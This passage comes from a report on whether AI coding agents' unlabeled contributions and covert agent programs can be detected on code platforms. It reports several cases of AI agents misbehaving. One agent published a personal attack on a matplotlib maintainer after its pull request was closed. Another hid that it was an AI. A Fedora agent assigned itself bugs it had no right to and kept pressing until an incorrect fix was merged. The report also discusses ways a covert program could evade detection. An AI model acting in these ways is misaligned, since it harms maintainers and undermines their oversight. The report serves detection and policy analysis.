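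These mixed files are also artificial, and the models used to write them were not the strongest available in 2026. But the files resemble everyday development more closely than samples that each have a single author. A detector that does well on whole functions may therefore be of little use for identifying which part of a commit an agent wrote.

### Unfamiliar agents and later months

A detector in real use will encounter agents that were not in its training data. To simulate this, Horikawa and colleagues left one agent at a time out of the training data, along with every repository in which it appeared, and then tested whether the detector could separate that agent's commits from people's.

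| Agent left out of training | Commits by that agent | AUC, 32 measurements | AUC, words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 141,034 | 0.702 | 0.524 |
| Copilot | 27,179 | 0.706 | 0.630 |
| Cursor | 1,160 | 0.898 | 0.739 |
| Jules | 313 | 0.921 | 0.835 |
| Devin | 75 | 0.893 | 0.889 |

The word-based detector was the best one on agents in its training data, but it was close to guessing on Claude Code. It had evidently learned the vocabulary of particular tools. Message length and change size generalized better to new agents. The high figures for Cursor, Jules and Devin are based on few commits. They may also partly reflect the many long Claude Code messages in the training data, which would make any long message look like an agent's.

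A detector with a reasonable AUC can still be useless if its threshold is wrong. The researchers had to set the threshold using known agents, because in practice nobody would have labeled examples from an unknown agent. At that threshold, the detector that used 32 measurements found only about 700 of Claude Code's 141,034 commits. Its precision did not exceed 7 percent for any of the five agents.

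Detectors also become outdated. Horikawa and colleagues trained one on commits from June 2025 and tracked its performance without retraining it. Its AUC for Copilot fell from 0.83 in July 2025 to 0.61 in May 2026, then recovered to 0.78 by August. The likely cause is a temporary change in how Copilot's work reached the main branch. The share of Copilot's messages with an "Initial plan" line fell from 26 percent in February 2026 to 9 percent in April before rising again. Anyone using this detector to track Copilot could have mistaken the drop in detection for a drop in use.

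For Claude Code, the same detector's AUC stayed between 0.67 and 0.78, but its recall did not exceed 9 percent in any later month. Its precision rose from 0.028 to 0.320 over the period, but Claude Code's share of the commits also grew from 0.3 to 10.8 percent, which would have raised precision even if the detector had not improved.

Retraining partly helps. By August 2026, the word-based detector from June 2025 had an AUC of 0.631 for Claude Code, while a version trained on data up to July 2026 reached 0.801. But retraining requires recent commits with known authors, and in practice these come from agents that still label their commits.

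People can also change an agent's style on purpose, since the wording and length of its messages depend on the model, its settings and its instructions. Ghaleb points out that deleting marks does little to disguise Codex or Copilot, because their other habits remain, but that a determined person could reduce accuracy further by changing the style as well. None of the three studies tested its classifiers on deliberately disguised work, so their results describe agents writing in their normal style.

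### Agent work with human labels

The human labels in these experiments are also uncertain. Ghaleb found explicit signs of an agent in 334 of AIDev's human-labeled pull requests, or 5 percent. This count includes only marks specific to AI tools. Including ordinary co-author and sign-off lines, which people also use, would have roughly tripled it.

Ghaleb then scored the same pull requests with a classifier that was not given the marks. The marked ones were more common among the high scores, as they should be if the classifier had learned something real about agents.

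| Classifier's estimate that an agent wrote it | Share with an explicit AI mark |
|---|---|
| All human-labeled pull requests | 5.0% |
| Above 0.5 | 18.8% |
| Above 0.7 | 26.0% |
| Above 0.9 | 39.1% |

This is some of the best evidence that such classifiers work outside their own training labels, because AIDev had recorded these pull requests as human. In all, 693 pull requests, or 10.5 percent, scored above 0.5. Ghaleb calls this estimate circular and treats it as an upper bound on the share that agents wrote, because the classifier learned from the same human labels it was checking.

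But it probably isn't an upper bound. If 18.8 percent of the 693 pull requests had explicit marks of agent work, the classifier caught about 130 of the 334 marked ones and missed about 200. It probably missed unmarked agent work too. Its training data included other mislabeled pull requests as examples of human work, which made its task harder, and an agent may have contributed only a little to some of the 334. The true share of agent work in AIDev's human set is at least about 5 percent, but these scores can't establish how much higher it is.

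Ghaleb also read the 40 human-labeled pull requests with the highest scores. Thirty had the structured descriptions and commit messages typical of agents, and 14 of those also disclosed AI use. The other ten were inconclusive. Close reading, like the classifier, therefore doesn't settle who wrote a pull request.

Mislabeled items also affect the measured precision. If, hypothetically, a quarter of the 160,000 human-labeled commits that the word-based detector flagged were really unmarked agent work, its precision would be about 50 percent instead of 33. Horikawa and colleagues leave a manual check of high-scoring human-labeled commits for future work. The detector would also have missed some unmarked agent commits, so its true recall could be lower than measured.

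Human-labeled commits have become more like agents' commits. In the repositories that Horikawa and colleagues studied, the median human message grew from 7 words in 2020 and 2021 to 8 in 2023 and 2024, and to 9 in the period from June 2025. The median change was 16 lines in the first two periods and 21 in the third. These shifts are small, but they appear consistently across repositories and make detection harder. The detector with 32 measurements reached an AUC of 0.841 when agent commits were compared with human ones from 2023 and 2024, but only 0.792 when the human commits came from the same period as the agents' commits.

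People may be copying the style of their tools, using AI to write their commit messages, or taking on larger changes because AI makes them easier. Some of the newer commits counted as human may also be unmarked agent work. The data don't show which of these explanations are right, but a study that uses old human code as its baseline will make detection look easier than it now is.

### Estimating a share without judging each item

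A classifier that is too inaccurate to judge a single contribution can still help estimate how much of the code in a large collection is AI-written. If researchers know its false positive and false negative rates, they can correct the total without knowing which classifications are wrong.

Among the flagged items are some of the AI's and some of the people's. The share of all items that the classifier flags is therefore:

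flagged share = recall × AI share + false-positive rate × (1 − AI share)

Daniotti and colleagues rearranged this to find the AI share:

AI share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

In the example of 100 pull requests, the detector flagged 17 percent, with a recall of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 10 percent. The formula gives (17 − 10) / (80 − 10), or 10 percent, which is the agents' true share, even though more than half of the flagged pull requests were false positives.

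In the version that *Science* published, Daniotti and colleagues (2026) used this method to classify about five million Python functions from 31 million GitHub commits by 160,097 developers in six countries. They estimated that AI wrote about 29 percent of the functions by US developers at the end of 2024. The estimates were 23 to 24 percent for Germany and France, 20 percent for India, and lower for China and Russia.

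The early years are a useful check, because a correct method should find almost no AI code before capable tools existed. The 2025 version of the paper reports a US share of 0 percent in 2020 and then sharp increases after the releases of Copilot, ChatGPT and GPT-4, a pattern that random errors would be unlikely to produce.

The correction is accurate only if the error rates used in it are accurate. If the detector in the example really had a false-positive rate of 12 percent, the true share would be about 7 percent instead of 10. If its recall were really 60 percent, the true share would be 14 percent. Such errors matter more when the true share is small. If it were 1 percent, underestimating the false-positive rate by one percentage point would more than double the estimate.

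Daniotti and colleagues measured their error rates on the artificial collection of functions, which may not represent GitHub in 2024. If people's code had become more like AI code since 2018, the classifier would flag more of it by mistake and the 29 percent figure would be too high. If developers edited AI code before committing it, the classifier would miss more of it and the figure would be too low. The published paper reports somewhat lower accuracy on newer models and on code from real conversations with chatbots. The description of the paper's data files, *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), lists Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, o3 and DeepSeek-V3 among the newer models. Retraining the classifier on their output improved the results.

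The 29 percent figure covers any function that AI largely wrote, including code that a developer accepted from autocomplete or copied from a chatbot, so it is not an estimate of agent work. The data also end just as commercial coding agents were beginning to spread. None of these studies includes a similar corrected estimate for unmarked agent commits. Such an estimate would require error rates for the agents in use at the time, and those rates can change quickly, as the results of Horikawa and colleagues show.

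The method also becomes less reliable as the group gets smaller. To follow individual developers, Daniotti and colleagues averaged the classifier's results over eight functions at a time, so few that one or two mistakes can considerably change a person's estimated AI use. When the researchers averaged over more functions, the estimated effect of AI on developers' output grew, which they attribute to lower measurement error. However, they could no longer tell as precisely when a developer's use of AI had changed.

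## Cases in which agent or false authorship stayed hidden

A few documented cases can show how people discover agent work that was never labeled, which the classifier experiments can't. In some cases, people didn't know that an AI had written a change, while in others they recognized an agent but couldn't tell who was running it.

### A kernel patch written by a language model

Longtime Linux kernel developer Sasha Levin emailed a patch (a proposed change) dated March 23, 2025. The patch, *tracing* (Levin, 2025), replaced a hand-written hash table, a structure for looking up items quickly, with the kernel's standard one. It added 7 lines and deleted 12, and its message had Levin's sign-off but didn't mention any tool. The maintainer accepted it, and it became part of Linux 6.15.

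Three months later, Levin presented the patch at a conference as an example of what language models do well. Corbet (2025) reports in *Supporting kernel development with large language models* that a model had written the whole patch, including its commit message, and that Levin had reviewed and tested it. A model had also written a script accepted for kernel version 6.16.

Steve Rostedt, the maintainer who had taken the patch, commented under the article that this was the first he had heard of it. "I shouldn't be finding this out by reading LWN articles," he wrote. He had thought the change looked machine-made and supposed that Levin had a new code analyzer. He considered asking about it but didn't.

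Within hours of the article's publication, a reader noticed that the patch had mistakenly dropped a marker that tells the kernel to store the table with other data that rarely changes. The effect on speed is probably negligible. Levin hadn't written the patch's code, and he missed the mistake even though he wrote the kernel's standard hash table code. Rostedt missed it because he trusted Levin, an experienced colleague, not to remove such a marker without saying so.

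Levin broke no disclosure rule, since the kernel had none for AI at the time. He pointed out that developers had been submitting patches generated by older tools for more than a decade. Rostedt replied that those developers normally say so in the message. *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (Corbet, 2025) describes how the dispute helped start the debate that led to the kernel's current rule.

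In an earlier patch, *tracing output*, Levin (2012) proposed the same conversion in the same file, long before language models could write kernel code. That patch added 8 lines and deleted 12, so the two changes are almost the same size. But the explanation in the 2012 message has 20 words, compared with 58 in the model's. This fits the finding that agents differ from people more in their messages than in their code, though a single pair proves little and Levin's habits may have changed in 13 years. It isn't known how many other kernel patches have a similar origin.

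### An agent whose operator was anonymous

In February 2026 a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun opened a pull request for matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. The pull request proposed a minor speed improvement described in an issue reserved for newcomers. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, closed the pull request. The account replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words that attacked him personally and accused him of prejudice.

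Few people familiar with such agents would have mistaken the account for a person. Willison (2026) considered the pull request clearly AI-generated and noticed that the profile was decorated with crabs, shrimps and lobsters. These are associated with OpenClaw, open-source software for running a personal AI agent. Shambaugh had also recognized the account as an agent before the attack. The operator's identity remained hidden, as did whether that person had ordered the post.

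In his blog series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explained that matplotlib requires a person to be involved in new code. The maintainers had also written up this issue to help beginners learn, which an agent's contribution wouldn't do. They later decided the improvement wasn't worth making anyway.

No one had claimed the agent, so Shambaugh asked for help analyzing its activity, and a reader showed him how to extract the account's data from GitHub. He reported on The Shamblog that the account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours in. The regular activity is good evidence that software was running the account. The operator could still have told it to write the attack, since an instruction would have left no trace on GitHub.

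The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. In a statement quoted on The Shamblog, the operator called the project a kind of social experiment in which the agent looked for bugs in scientific software and submitted fixes. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine and had its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. According to the statement, the operator usually sent replies of five to ten words, such as "respond how you want", and neither ordered the attack nor read it before it was published.

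Shambaugh estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent had acted on its own, a 20 percent chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a person had pretended to be an agent. He cited the continuous activity, the speed of the writing and a later apology from the agent as evidence for the first explanation. The operator's post also had spelling mistakes and curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts used straight apostrophes, so different authors probably wrote them.

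But Shambaugh acknowledged that the operator could have made up the whole statement, including the file of personality instructions published with it. There were no logs of the agent's activity outside GitHub, and the operator had kept the agent running for days after the attack. The percentages are therefore an informed guess by the person who was attacked. He found some clues to the operator's location but decided not to publish them.

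### Kai Gritun

Another agent active that month attracted less attention because its code was useful. Apostol reports in *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* that an account named Kai Gritun opened more than 100 pull requests in two weeks. Maintainers merged some of them into well-known projects, including the build tool Nx and ESLint Plugin Unicorn, a set of code-checking rules. Neither the account's GitHub profile nor its website disclosed that Kai Gritun was an AI.

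The agent revealed itself when it emailed maintainers to offer paid services, citing its merged pull requests as proof of competence. The developer Nolan Lawson learned from one of these emails that he was dealing with an agent, according to a CSO Online article reposted on longform.social. People who saw only the pull requests had no such disclosure.

Socket, a software supply chain security company, called the activity "reputation farming" because the account seemed to be building a record that would make it look trustworthy. It found nothing malicious and acknowledged that the projects had received real improvements. The account also advertised paid help with setting up OpenClaw, so a commercial motive is at least as plausible as preparation for an attack. The email didn't establish who ran the agent or how much that person supervised it.

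The pace might have raised suspicions earlier, since a hundred pull requests in two weeks is a lot for one person. But the bulk submitters at DataFusion show that such accounts are no longer rare, and each project saw only its own share of the total.

### An agent in a Fedora contributor's account

On May 27, 2026, Adam Williamson, who works on quality assurance for the Linux distribution Fedora, wrote to a contributor whose account appeared to be using an AI agent to handle bug reports, with erratic results. He copied in two Fedora mailing lists. The account had assigned itself dozens of bugs it had no right to fix, and had closed others with generated comments. In one case it confidently blamed a computer's firmware and recommended installing a driver that Williamson thought might cause further problems.

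The agent had also submitted an incorrect fix for Anaconda, Fedora's installer. When the maintainer objected, the agent kept offering justifications until the maintainer merged the fix. The change shipped in Anaconda 45.5 on May 26, and the developers removed it a week later in version 45.6, according to The Context (2026). An Anaconda developer wrote that the team had spent a lot of time on what "looked like a new eager contributor". The replies had seemed a bit strange but were plausible and answered the team's questions.

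The contributor replied that somebody had stolen the account's credentials and that the agent wasn't theirs. But the contributor's new GitHub account was only an hour old, and the emails differed from the same person's earlier ones in style and technical headers. Williamson suspected that an AI had helped write them too. He saw three possibilities: the contributor was telling the truth, the contributor had been running the agent all along, or an attacker still controlled the email address and was writing the replies.

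*An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc*, from It's FOSS, reports the hijacking as fact, but the mailing list thread leaves all three explanations open. Fedora revoked the account's group privileges, according to *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere*, an LWN summary reposted by LinuxBot.

Williamson reviewed everything the account had done in the bug tracker that year. Its work in January looked legitimate, and it was then inactive until April, when it made the first suspicious change. From May 12 it made such changes steadily. He also found related submissions from two GitHub accounts and one account on the code-hosting site of KDE, a desktop software project. Someone who looked only at GitHub would have seen two apparently separate newcomers, because the history that connected them was in the bug tracker.

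None of this activity looked outright malicious to Williamson. The installer developer was still worried, because an attacker trying to win the team's trust could have started the same way.

### Claude Code's "undercover mode"

On March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally included about 500,000 lines of Claude Code's source code in a public release. A spokesperson called it a packaging mistake caused by human error, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). People who studied the code found a feature called "undercover mode".

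The security company Trend Micro describes the feature as a safeguard that keeps the AI from revealing internal information, such as model codenames, when Anthropic staff contribute to public repositories. *Inside Claude Code*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes it as a way for the agent to commit files without leaving a signature or any other sign of its involvement.

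Both descriptions can be accurate, since a commit with no trace of the agent also hides which model wrote it. But an ordinary co-author line could name Claude without specifying the model, so protecting a codename doesn't require removing every mark. It is unclear why the mode does so. Anthropic's explanation in Axios covers only how the code became public, and these accounts of the mode's purpose come from outsiders who read the code.

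The leak proves that the feature existed but doesn't show how long Anthropic had had it, how often staff used it or which public commits it affected. Any commits made this way would look like those of any other Claude Code user who had turned off attribution, so they alone would be unlikely to reveal that an organization had built the omission into its tool.

### Two earlier deceptions without AI

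People hid who they were and what they were doing on code platforms long before agents could. In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent Linux maintainers deliberately flawed patches under invented names to test whether reviewers would catch the mistakes. The researchers disclosed the experiment themselves in a paper. In April 2021, after another member of the group had sent more poor patches, the kernel's maintainers banned contributions from the whole university. Developers then rechecked hundreds of the university's earlier patches and found most of them sound.

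In the other, far more dangerous case, someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing in 2021 to xz, a compression program found on most Linux systems. After making many useful changes, they became a maintainer. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan published two versions with a hidden backdoor that could give an attacker control of a computer through its remote login service.

Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to a backdoor in xz, a data compression tool, and published his findings on March 29, 2024, before the affected versions had reached most users. The person or group who added the backdoor under the name Jia Tan has never been publicly identified.

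Jia Tan kept up the deception for more than two years and was discovered because of a fault in the backdoor, not because the earlier contributions looked suspicious. An undeclared agent that submits only harmless, working code would not introduce such a fault.

### A disagreement that the evidence can't settle

Some suspected cases remain unresolved. In one, described at the start, the maintainer of the media player open-tv suspected that AI had written a pull request, but the contributor denied it. Horikawa and colleagues report that more than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment.

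That support shows how many people found the maintainer's judgment convincing, but they had no more evidence than the maintainer did. A pull request that adds 8,770 lines is unusual, and it would be reasonable to ask how the contributor produced it. But size alone can't show whether an agent wrote the code or a person wrote it over months and submitted it all at once. Records from the contributor's editor or an AI provider might settle the matter, but the pull request doesn't include them.

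A researcher would label these commits as human when relying on marks of agent authorship, but as an agent's when relying on the maintainer's opinion. Horikawa and colleagues leave the question open, so this pull request is only a possible example of concealed AI work.

### What exposed each case

The table leaves out open-tv because nothing has been established there.

| Case | What was hidden | For how long | How it came to light |
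|---|---|---|---|
| Levin's kernel patch | A model wrote it | Three months | Levin's own conference talk |
| matplotlib | Who ran the agent | About a week; name still unknown | The operator came forward |
| Kai Gritun | An agent wrote the pull requests | About two weeks | The agent's own email |
| Fedora | An agent was using the account | Two to seven weeks | Odd behavior in the bug tracker |
| Claude Code | A mode that removed signs of the agent | Unknown | Accidental release of source code |
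| University of Minnesota | The patches were a test | Months | The researchers' own paper |
| xz | The contributor's purpose and identity | More than two years; identity still unknown | Slow logins |

In four of these seven cases, the people or agent responsible revealed the hidden fact themselves. Levin was presenting work he was pleased with and Kai Gritun was advertising, so not all of these disclosures were confessions. The Claude Code leak also came from inside the organization, though by accident.

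Outsiders uncovered only the Fedora and xz cases. Both times, someone noticed a problem with the software or the bug reports and traced it to the account responsible, rather than checking a sample of ordinary contributions for hidden authors. Such problems are most likely when the work is careless or harmful, so this is a poor way to find competent agents.

Deliberate investigation mostly helped after an account had been exposed. Shambaugh used activity data to assess how autonomous the matplotlib agent was, and Williamson found related accounts on other sites. Both started with a known account. Without one, they would have had to search millions of developers' records for a pattern they couldn't yet describe.

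None of the cases began with an authorship classifier. People did use writing style as evidence, as when Willison judged the matplotlib pull request to be AI-generated and Williamson doubted the contributor's emails, but they also drew on other clues such as the account's profile or the email headers. A classifier might have flagged some of this work if anyone had run one. Levin's patch would have been difficult to classify, because human kernel developers also often explain small changes at length.

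This list includes only cases that someone has exposed, which is its most serious limitation. Readers therefore can't use it to estimate how common hidden agent work is or how long such work usually stays hidden. A large share of the listed cases were disclosed voluntarily, but this doesn't mean that most people eventually disclose. If a thousand developers submit unmarked agent work and three later mention it in talks, the list can include only those three.

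Cases that make a good story, such as an agent that attacks a maintainer or a backdoor found by chance, are also more likely to be on the list. The least likely are those in which an agent submits correct, routine changes from an established account at a normal pace, and its operator never mentions it. Levin's patch was nearly such a case until he spoke about it. Its commit message still doesn't mention a model, so a researcher who searches the kernel's history for signs of agent authorship would count the patch as human work.

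## Whether code-hosting data could reveal an undeclared agent program

An organization has an undeclared agent program if it develops or uses autonomous agents and conceals this from people entitled to know. People ask whether code platforms could expose such a program mainly because of proposals to allow AI tools but restrict autonomous general agents. Enforcers of such a rule would need signs of a breach, and public platforms hold billions of commits that anyone can examine.

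### Proposals to allow tools but not autonomous agents

*Engineering the future*, a chapter of the physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, argues that developers should build "Tool AI", not systems that combine high capability, generality and autonomy. They could build a capable but narrow system, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo, or a general one that only answers questions. People would have to stay closely involved in what a system does. A system that acts by itself would need a guarantee limiting its actions, including a figure for how likely the guarantee is to fail.

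Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, describe five levels of AI system according to who is in control, from a model that has no influence on what a program does next to one that writes and runs new code. They oppose developing the highest level but think systems that leave people some control can have a better balance of benefits and risks. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes avoiding agency altogether with a "Scientist AI", which would estimate the probability of answers to questions and pursue no goals of its own.

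*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would restrict research that leads to more capable general models while allowing safe narrow ones. In the United States, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, as summarized by Sanders and Casar, would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal agency has rules in place. The bill doesn't ban agents as such, but its prison sentences of up to 20 years would give anyone doing prohibited work a strong reason to hide it.

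*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with a treaty restricting such research. One is to watch for public clues, such as published findings, which Scher thinks might work against people who break the rules without hiding it. Commits, pull requests and bug reports could provide similar clues.

### The argument in five premises

For code-hosting data to reveal a concealed program, all of the following would have to be true:

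1. Some of the program's work reaches public platforms.
2. The work leaves traces there that an outsider can find.
3. Those traces differ from the traces of ordinary, permitted agent use.
4. An investigator can tie them to an organization.
5. The investigator can afford the false alarms.

### Whether the work reaches public platforms

About 82 percent of the code on GitHub is in private repositories, according to Heise's *GitHub*. An organization can also run Git on its own servers instead of using GitHub.

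A developer can build an agent without contributing publicly. It can download public projects, have the agent fix old bugs on the developer's machines, and compare the results with the fixes that maintainers accepted. Only the platform would have a record of the downloads, which would look like any other user's.

The necessary research can also require little computing power. Scher cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher considers a cluster of that size effectively undetectable and calls secret data centers the hardest problem for verification. People could run experiments on a small cluster for months without opening a pull request.

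An organization might have good reasons to run agents on public platforms. Maintainers raise objections that a test on old bugs can't reproduce, accounts with a record of merged work look more trustworthy, and many companies need fixes in open-source software that their products use. These are mostly reasons to deploy an agent publicly once it works, so public data is more likely to show a program's use of agents than the research behind them. The organization can also avoid public platforms entirely.

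### What traces it might leave

The most useful trace would be a mistake, such as an engineer forgetting to change a new agent's default name before it commits. There is some evidence that agents' names appear in public commits before the agents are publicly available. In the public archive that Khosravani and Mockus searched, the first commits by Copilot's coding agent date from November 2024 and the first by Jules from February 2025. According to Horikawa and colleagues, both agents became available to the public in May 2025, about six and three months later, respectively.

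The companies weren't necessarily hiding anything, since developers often test products with selected users before launch. Git doesn't check dates, so the earliest dates could be wrong. More importantly, Khosravani and Mockus knew which names to search for. Somebody monitoring new commits in early 2025 would have had to notice an unfamiliar name among those of millions of developers and ordinary bots. That is possible if the name contains a word such as "agent", but someone running a program secretly can give it a normal human name.

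Configuration files could also reveal a program. An internal agent may read instructions from a file with an unusual name, and a developer may accidentally upload that file to a public repository. New file names can spread quickly. GEMINI.md files configure one of Google's agents, and Khosravani and Mockus found none in their December 2024 snapshot but 19,453 in April 2026. An investigator could look for new file names that appear in several unrelated projects at once. However, a developer can tell Git to ignore a file, which normally keeps it out of commits.

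A group of pull requests might also share a style that matches no known agent. Ghaleb's AgenTag system groups pull requests by similarity. Ghaleb compares this to face recognition, where a system can match two pictures of the same person without identifying them. An investigator could similarly check whether one unknown agent wrote the pull requests from 30 different accounts.

Looking for a group of contributions with an unfamiliar style would be one of the more promising ways to find an undeclared agent program, but Ghaleb didn't test this on a group hidden among human contributions. Such a group could also come from a new commercial product, a company's pull request template or a class of students with the same assignment. And the search would miss a program that uses a popular model with its usual instructions, because its style would be familiar.

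Timing is another possible clue. Khosravani and Mockus cite earlier research in which bots stood out for bursts of activity, formulaic messages and changes to a narrow range of files. They point out that these patterns may not apply to AI agents, which write much more varied code under humanlike identities. A burst across many repositories would still be worth examining, but the accounts that flooded Apache DataFusion showed the same pattern, and nothing suggests that a secret program was behind them. An operator can also avoid bursts by submitting work slowly.

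### Ordinary agents leave the same traces

A detector that flagged every agent-written commit and no human ones still could not distinguish a concealed program from ordinary agent use. Agents wrote 5.9 percent of the commits in Horikawa and colleagues' test. At that rate, the detector would flag 590 of 10,000 commits, and if one came from a concealed program, the other 589 would be ordinary agent use. If agents wrote 40 percent of the commits, roughly their share of new pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, the program's commit would be one of 4,000 flagged.

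An investigator could first remove contributions marked as agent-written, which would help a lot if most permitted agent work carried such a mark. But an undeclared program could also mark its contributions. Its agents could leave the standard Claude Code co-author line on every commit, and the program would look like one of that product's many customers. Removing the marked commits would then remove the program's work too.

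The investigator therefore needs to know whether AI wrote a change and, among other things, which system did, because an organization might have permission to use one model but not another. A co-author line may name the product but not the model.

The investigator also needs to know who ran the agent, because a student using a commercial product and a laboratory testing a secret system may commit exactly the same code.

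How autonomously the agent worked also matters. Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints". Any coding agent that writes a function and runs the tests already writes and runs code, so whether it is fully autonomous depends largely on its constraints. These are in the agent's settings and its operator's permissions, which the finished commit doesn't contain. Activity around the clock suggests that nobody was approving each step, as with the agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer, but it doesn't show whether someone had set limits in advance or could have stopped the agent.

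A law that banned all coding agents would make an undeclared agent program easier to detect, because any agent commit would be a sign of a breach. But it would also ban a tool that developers now use for a large share of their everyday work, which goes well beyond what these proposals aim to prevent.

### Who ran it: public data and platform-held data

Researchers can already link some accounts using public data. World of Code, the archive that Khosravani and Mockus used, contains about 38 million raw author identities. Its software groups identities that seem to belong to the same person, based on shared features such as a distinctive name or the first part of an email address. This works for developers who use several computers or misspell their own address, but it would not link 30 accounts that an operator created with unrelated names and addresses.

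The company that runs the platform has much better information than outsiders do. It can see where logins come from and which access token an automated request uses. An access token is a long code that lets a program act for an account without its password. The table compares what outsiders can see with what a platform such as GitHub may hold.

| Question | Public data | Platform-held data |
|---|---|---|
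| Do several accounts have one operator? | Similar names, style or timing | Shared network addresses, recovery emails or payment details |
| Which system made the change? | Attribution marks, if any | The registered app or token behind an automated request |
| How closely did a person supervise it? | Pace and hours of activity | Login times, and session logs for agents that run on the platform |
| Who employs or pays the operator? | Whatever the profile states | Billing records and membership of private organizations |

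If 30 accounts had nothing in common publicly but all submitted pull requests from one company's network, using access tokens created on the same afternoon, the platform could discover this in minutes, while an outsider might never find it. Platform-held data therefore makes the fourth premise, a link to an organization, much more plausible.

Code-hosting data can still miss an undeclared agent program. An operator can give each account its own token and connect through separate cloud providers. When an agent runs on an employee's laptop with that employee's credentials, its activity looks like the employee's own work. If the accounts are spread over GitHub, GitLab and smaller sites, several companies would have to compare their records to connect them.

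A platform also can't simply hand private records to researchers or foreign inspectors, so an investigator would normally need legal authority and probably some evidence already. GitHub's owner, Microsoft, sells coding agents itself. Governments that don't trust one another may not want to rely on one company's account of its own logs, particularly if the suspected program belongs to that company or one of its customers.

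### The cost of false alarms

Horikawa and colleagues' best detector shows how quickly false alarms add up. They report its precision and recall but not its false-positive rate, which follows from the other figures:

false-positive rate = (recall × base rate × (1 − precision)) / (precision × (1 − base rate))

With a recall of 0.497, a precision of 0.332 and a base rate of 0.059, the detector flags about half of the agent commits and about 6.3 percent of the human ones.

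Suppose that one commit in 10,000 comes from a concealed program, that people wrote all the others, and that the detector detects the program's agent as well as it detects familiar ones. Out of 10 million commits, 1,000 belong to the program, and the detector flags 497 of them. It also flags about 627,000 human commits, so about one flag in 1,260 is correct. If a person spent ten minutes on each flag, finding one of the program's commits would take about 210 hours.

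Those assumptions are generous. If agents used for permitted work wrote 40 percent of the commits, the detector would flag half of those too, and only about one flagged commit in 4,800 would come from the program. The platform's size makes this worse. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that developers and agents uploaded work to GitHub 17.9 billion times in the year to September 30, 2026. One upload can contain several commits, and every billion human commits would produce about 63 million false flags.

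The detector may also recognize an undeclared agent less well than one it was trained on. In tests on agents left out of training, 6.9 percent of one detector's flags were correct for Claude Code, hardly better than the 6.0 percent expected from choosing commits at random. The figure for Cursor was also 6.9 percent, but random choice would have been right only 1.0 percent of the time. An investigator couldn't know in advance which case an undeclared agent would resemble.

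### Combining many commits from one account

Looking at accounts instead of single commits seems to solve much of the problem, because several commits from one account that look machine-written are stronger evidence together than any one alone.

Suppose that one account in 10,000 belongs to the program and that people write everything the other accounts submit. The starting odds that a given account belongs to the program are then about 1 to 10,000. The detector flags 49.7% of agent commits and 6.3% of human ones, so a flagged commit multiplies the odds by 0.497/0.063, or about 7.9. An unflagged commit multiplies them by 0.503/0.937, or about 0.54.

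The detector flags about half of an agent's commits, so an account that belongs to the program will have both flagged and unflagged commits. On average, each commit multiplies the odds that the account belongs to the program by about 2.05 (a geometric mean, because the factors multiply). Thirteen commits multiply the odds by about 11,000, enough to bring odds of 1 to 10,000 up to about even. Twenty commits, which many active developers make in a week, would bring the probability to around 99 percent.

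This result is weaker than it looks because the detector's errors are almost certainly not independent, meaning that a mistake on one commit makes a mistake on the next more likely. The detector relies heavily on message length, and someone who writes three careful paragraphs about one change will probably do the same for the next, so the detector will keep flagging that person. A project that requires detailed messages can have the same effect on all its contributors.

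In the worst case, the detector flags every commit by 6.3 percent of people and none by anyone else. Its average false-positive rate is still 6.3 percent, but an account's later commits add no information after the first. If the program's accounts are just as consistent, with half always flagged and half never, thirteen flagged commits are no stronger evidence than one, and only about one suspicion in 1,260 is correct.

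The truth is probably somewhere in between. A common approximation treats *n* related observations as equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones:

independent equivalent = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation)

If results for commits from the same account had a correlation of 0.3, thirteen commits would count as fewer than three independent ones. Even a thousand would count as only about 3.3, which would improve the odds from 1 in 10,000 to roughly 1 in 900. The 0.3 is only an example, because Horikawa and colleagues measured errors by commit and not by account, so nobody knows the real correlation for their detector.

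An investigator could measure how often the detectors are wrong by testing them on accounts of known authorship, and could adjust each score for the person's usual message length. But the detectors lost most of their ability to recognize Claude Code when the commits compared were similar in size, so correcting for a person's habits would remove much of the evidence along with many of the errors.

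Pooling evidence also can't solve the problem of ordinary agent use. With enough independent evidence, an investigator could become almost certain that an agent writes an account's commits, but, as with the perfect AI detector described earlier, still wouldn't know whose agent it was.

### Searching a smaller group

False alarms are less of a problem if the investigator already has a reason to look at certain accounts. If the program wrote one in 100 of those accounts' commits and people wrote the rest, about one flag in 13 or 14 would be correct. Someone could reasonably check the flagged commits by hand.

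A search would most naturally start with employees of organizations that can build advanced agents. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research, far fewer than use GitHub. But these people are also among the most likely to use coding agents for permitted work, so the assumption that people wrote the other 99 commits is least realistic for them.

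An investigator could avoid this problem by narrowing the search to, for example, accounts that share an unexplained access token or repositories that contain an unknown configuration file. The search would then depend on evidence about a particular system or operator, and writing style could help decide which accounts to examine first.

### Three kinds of program

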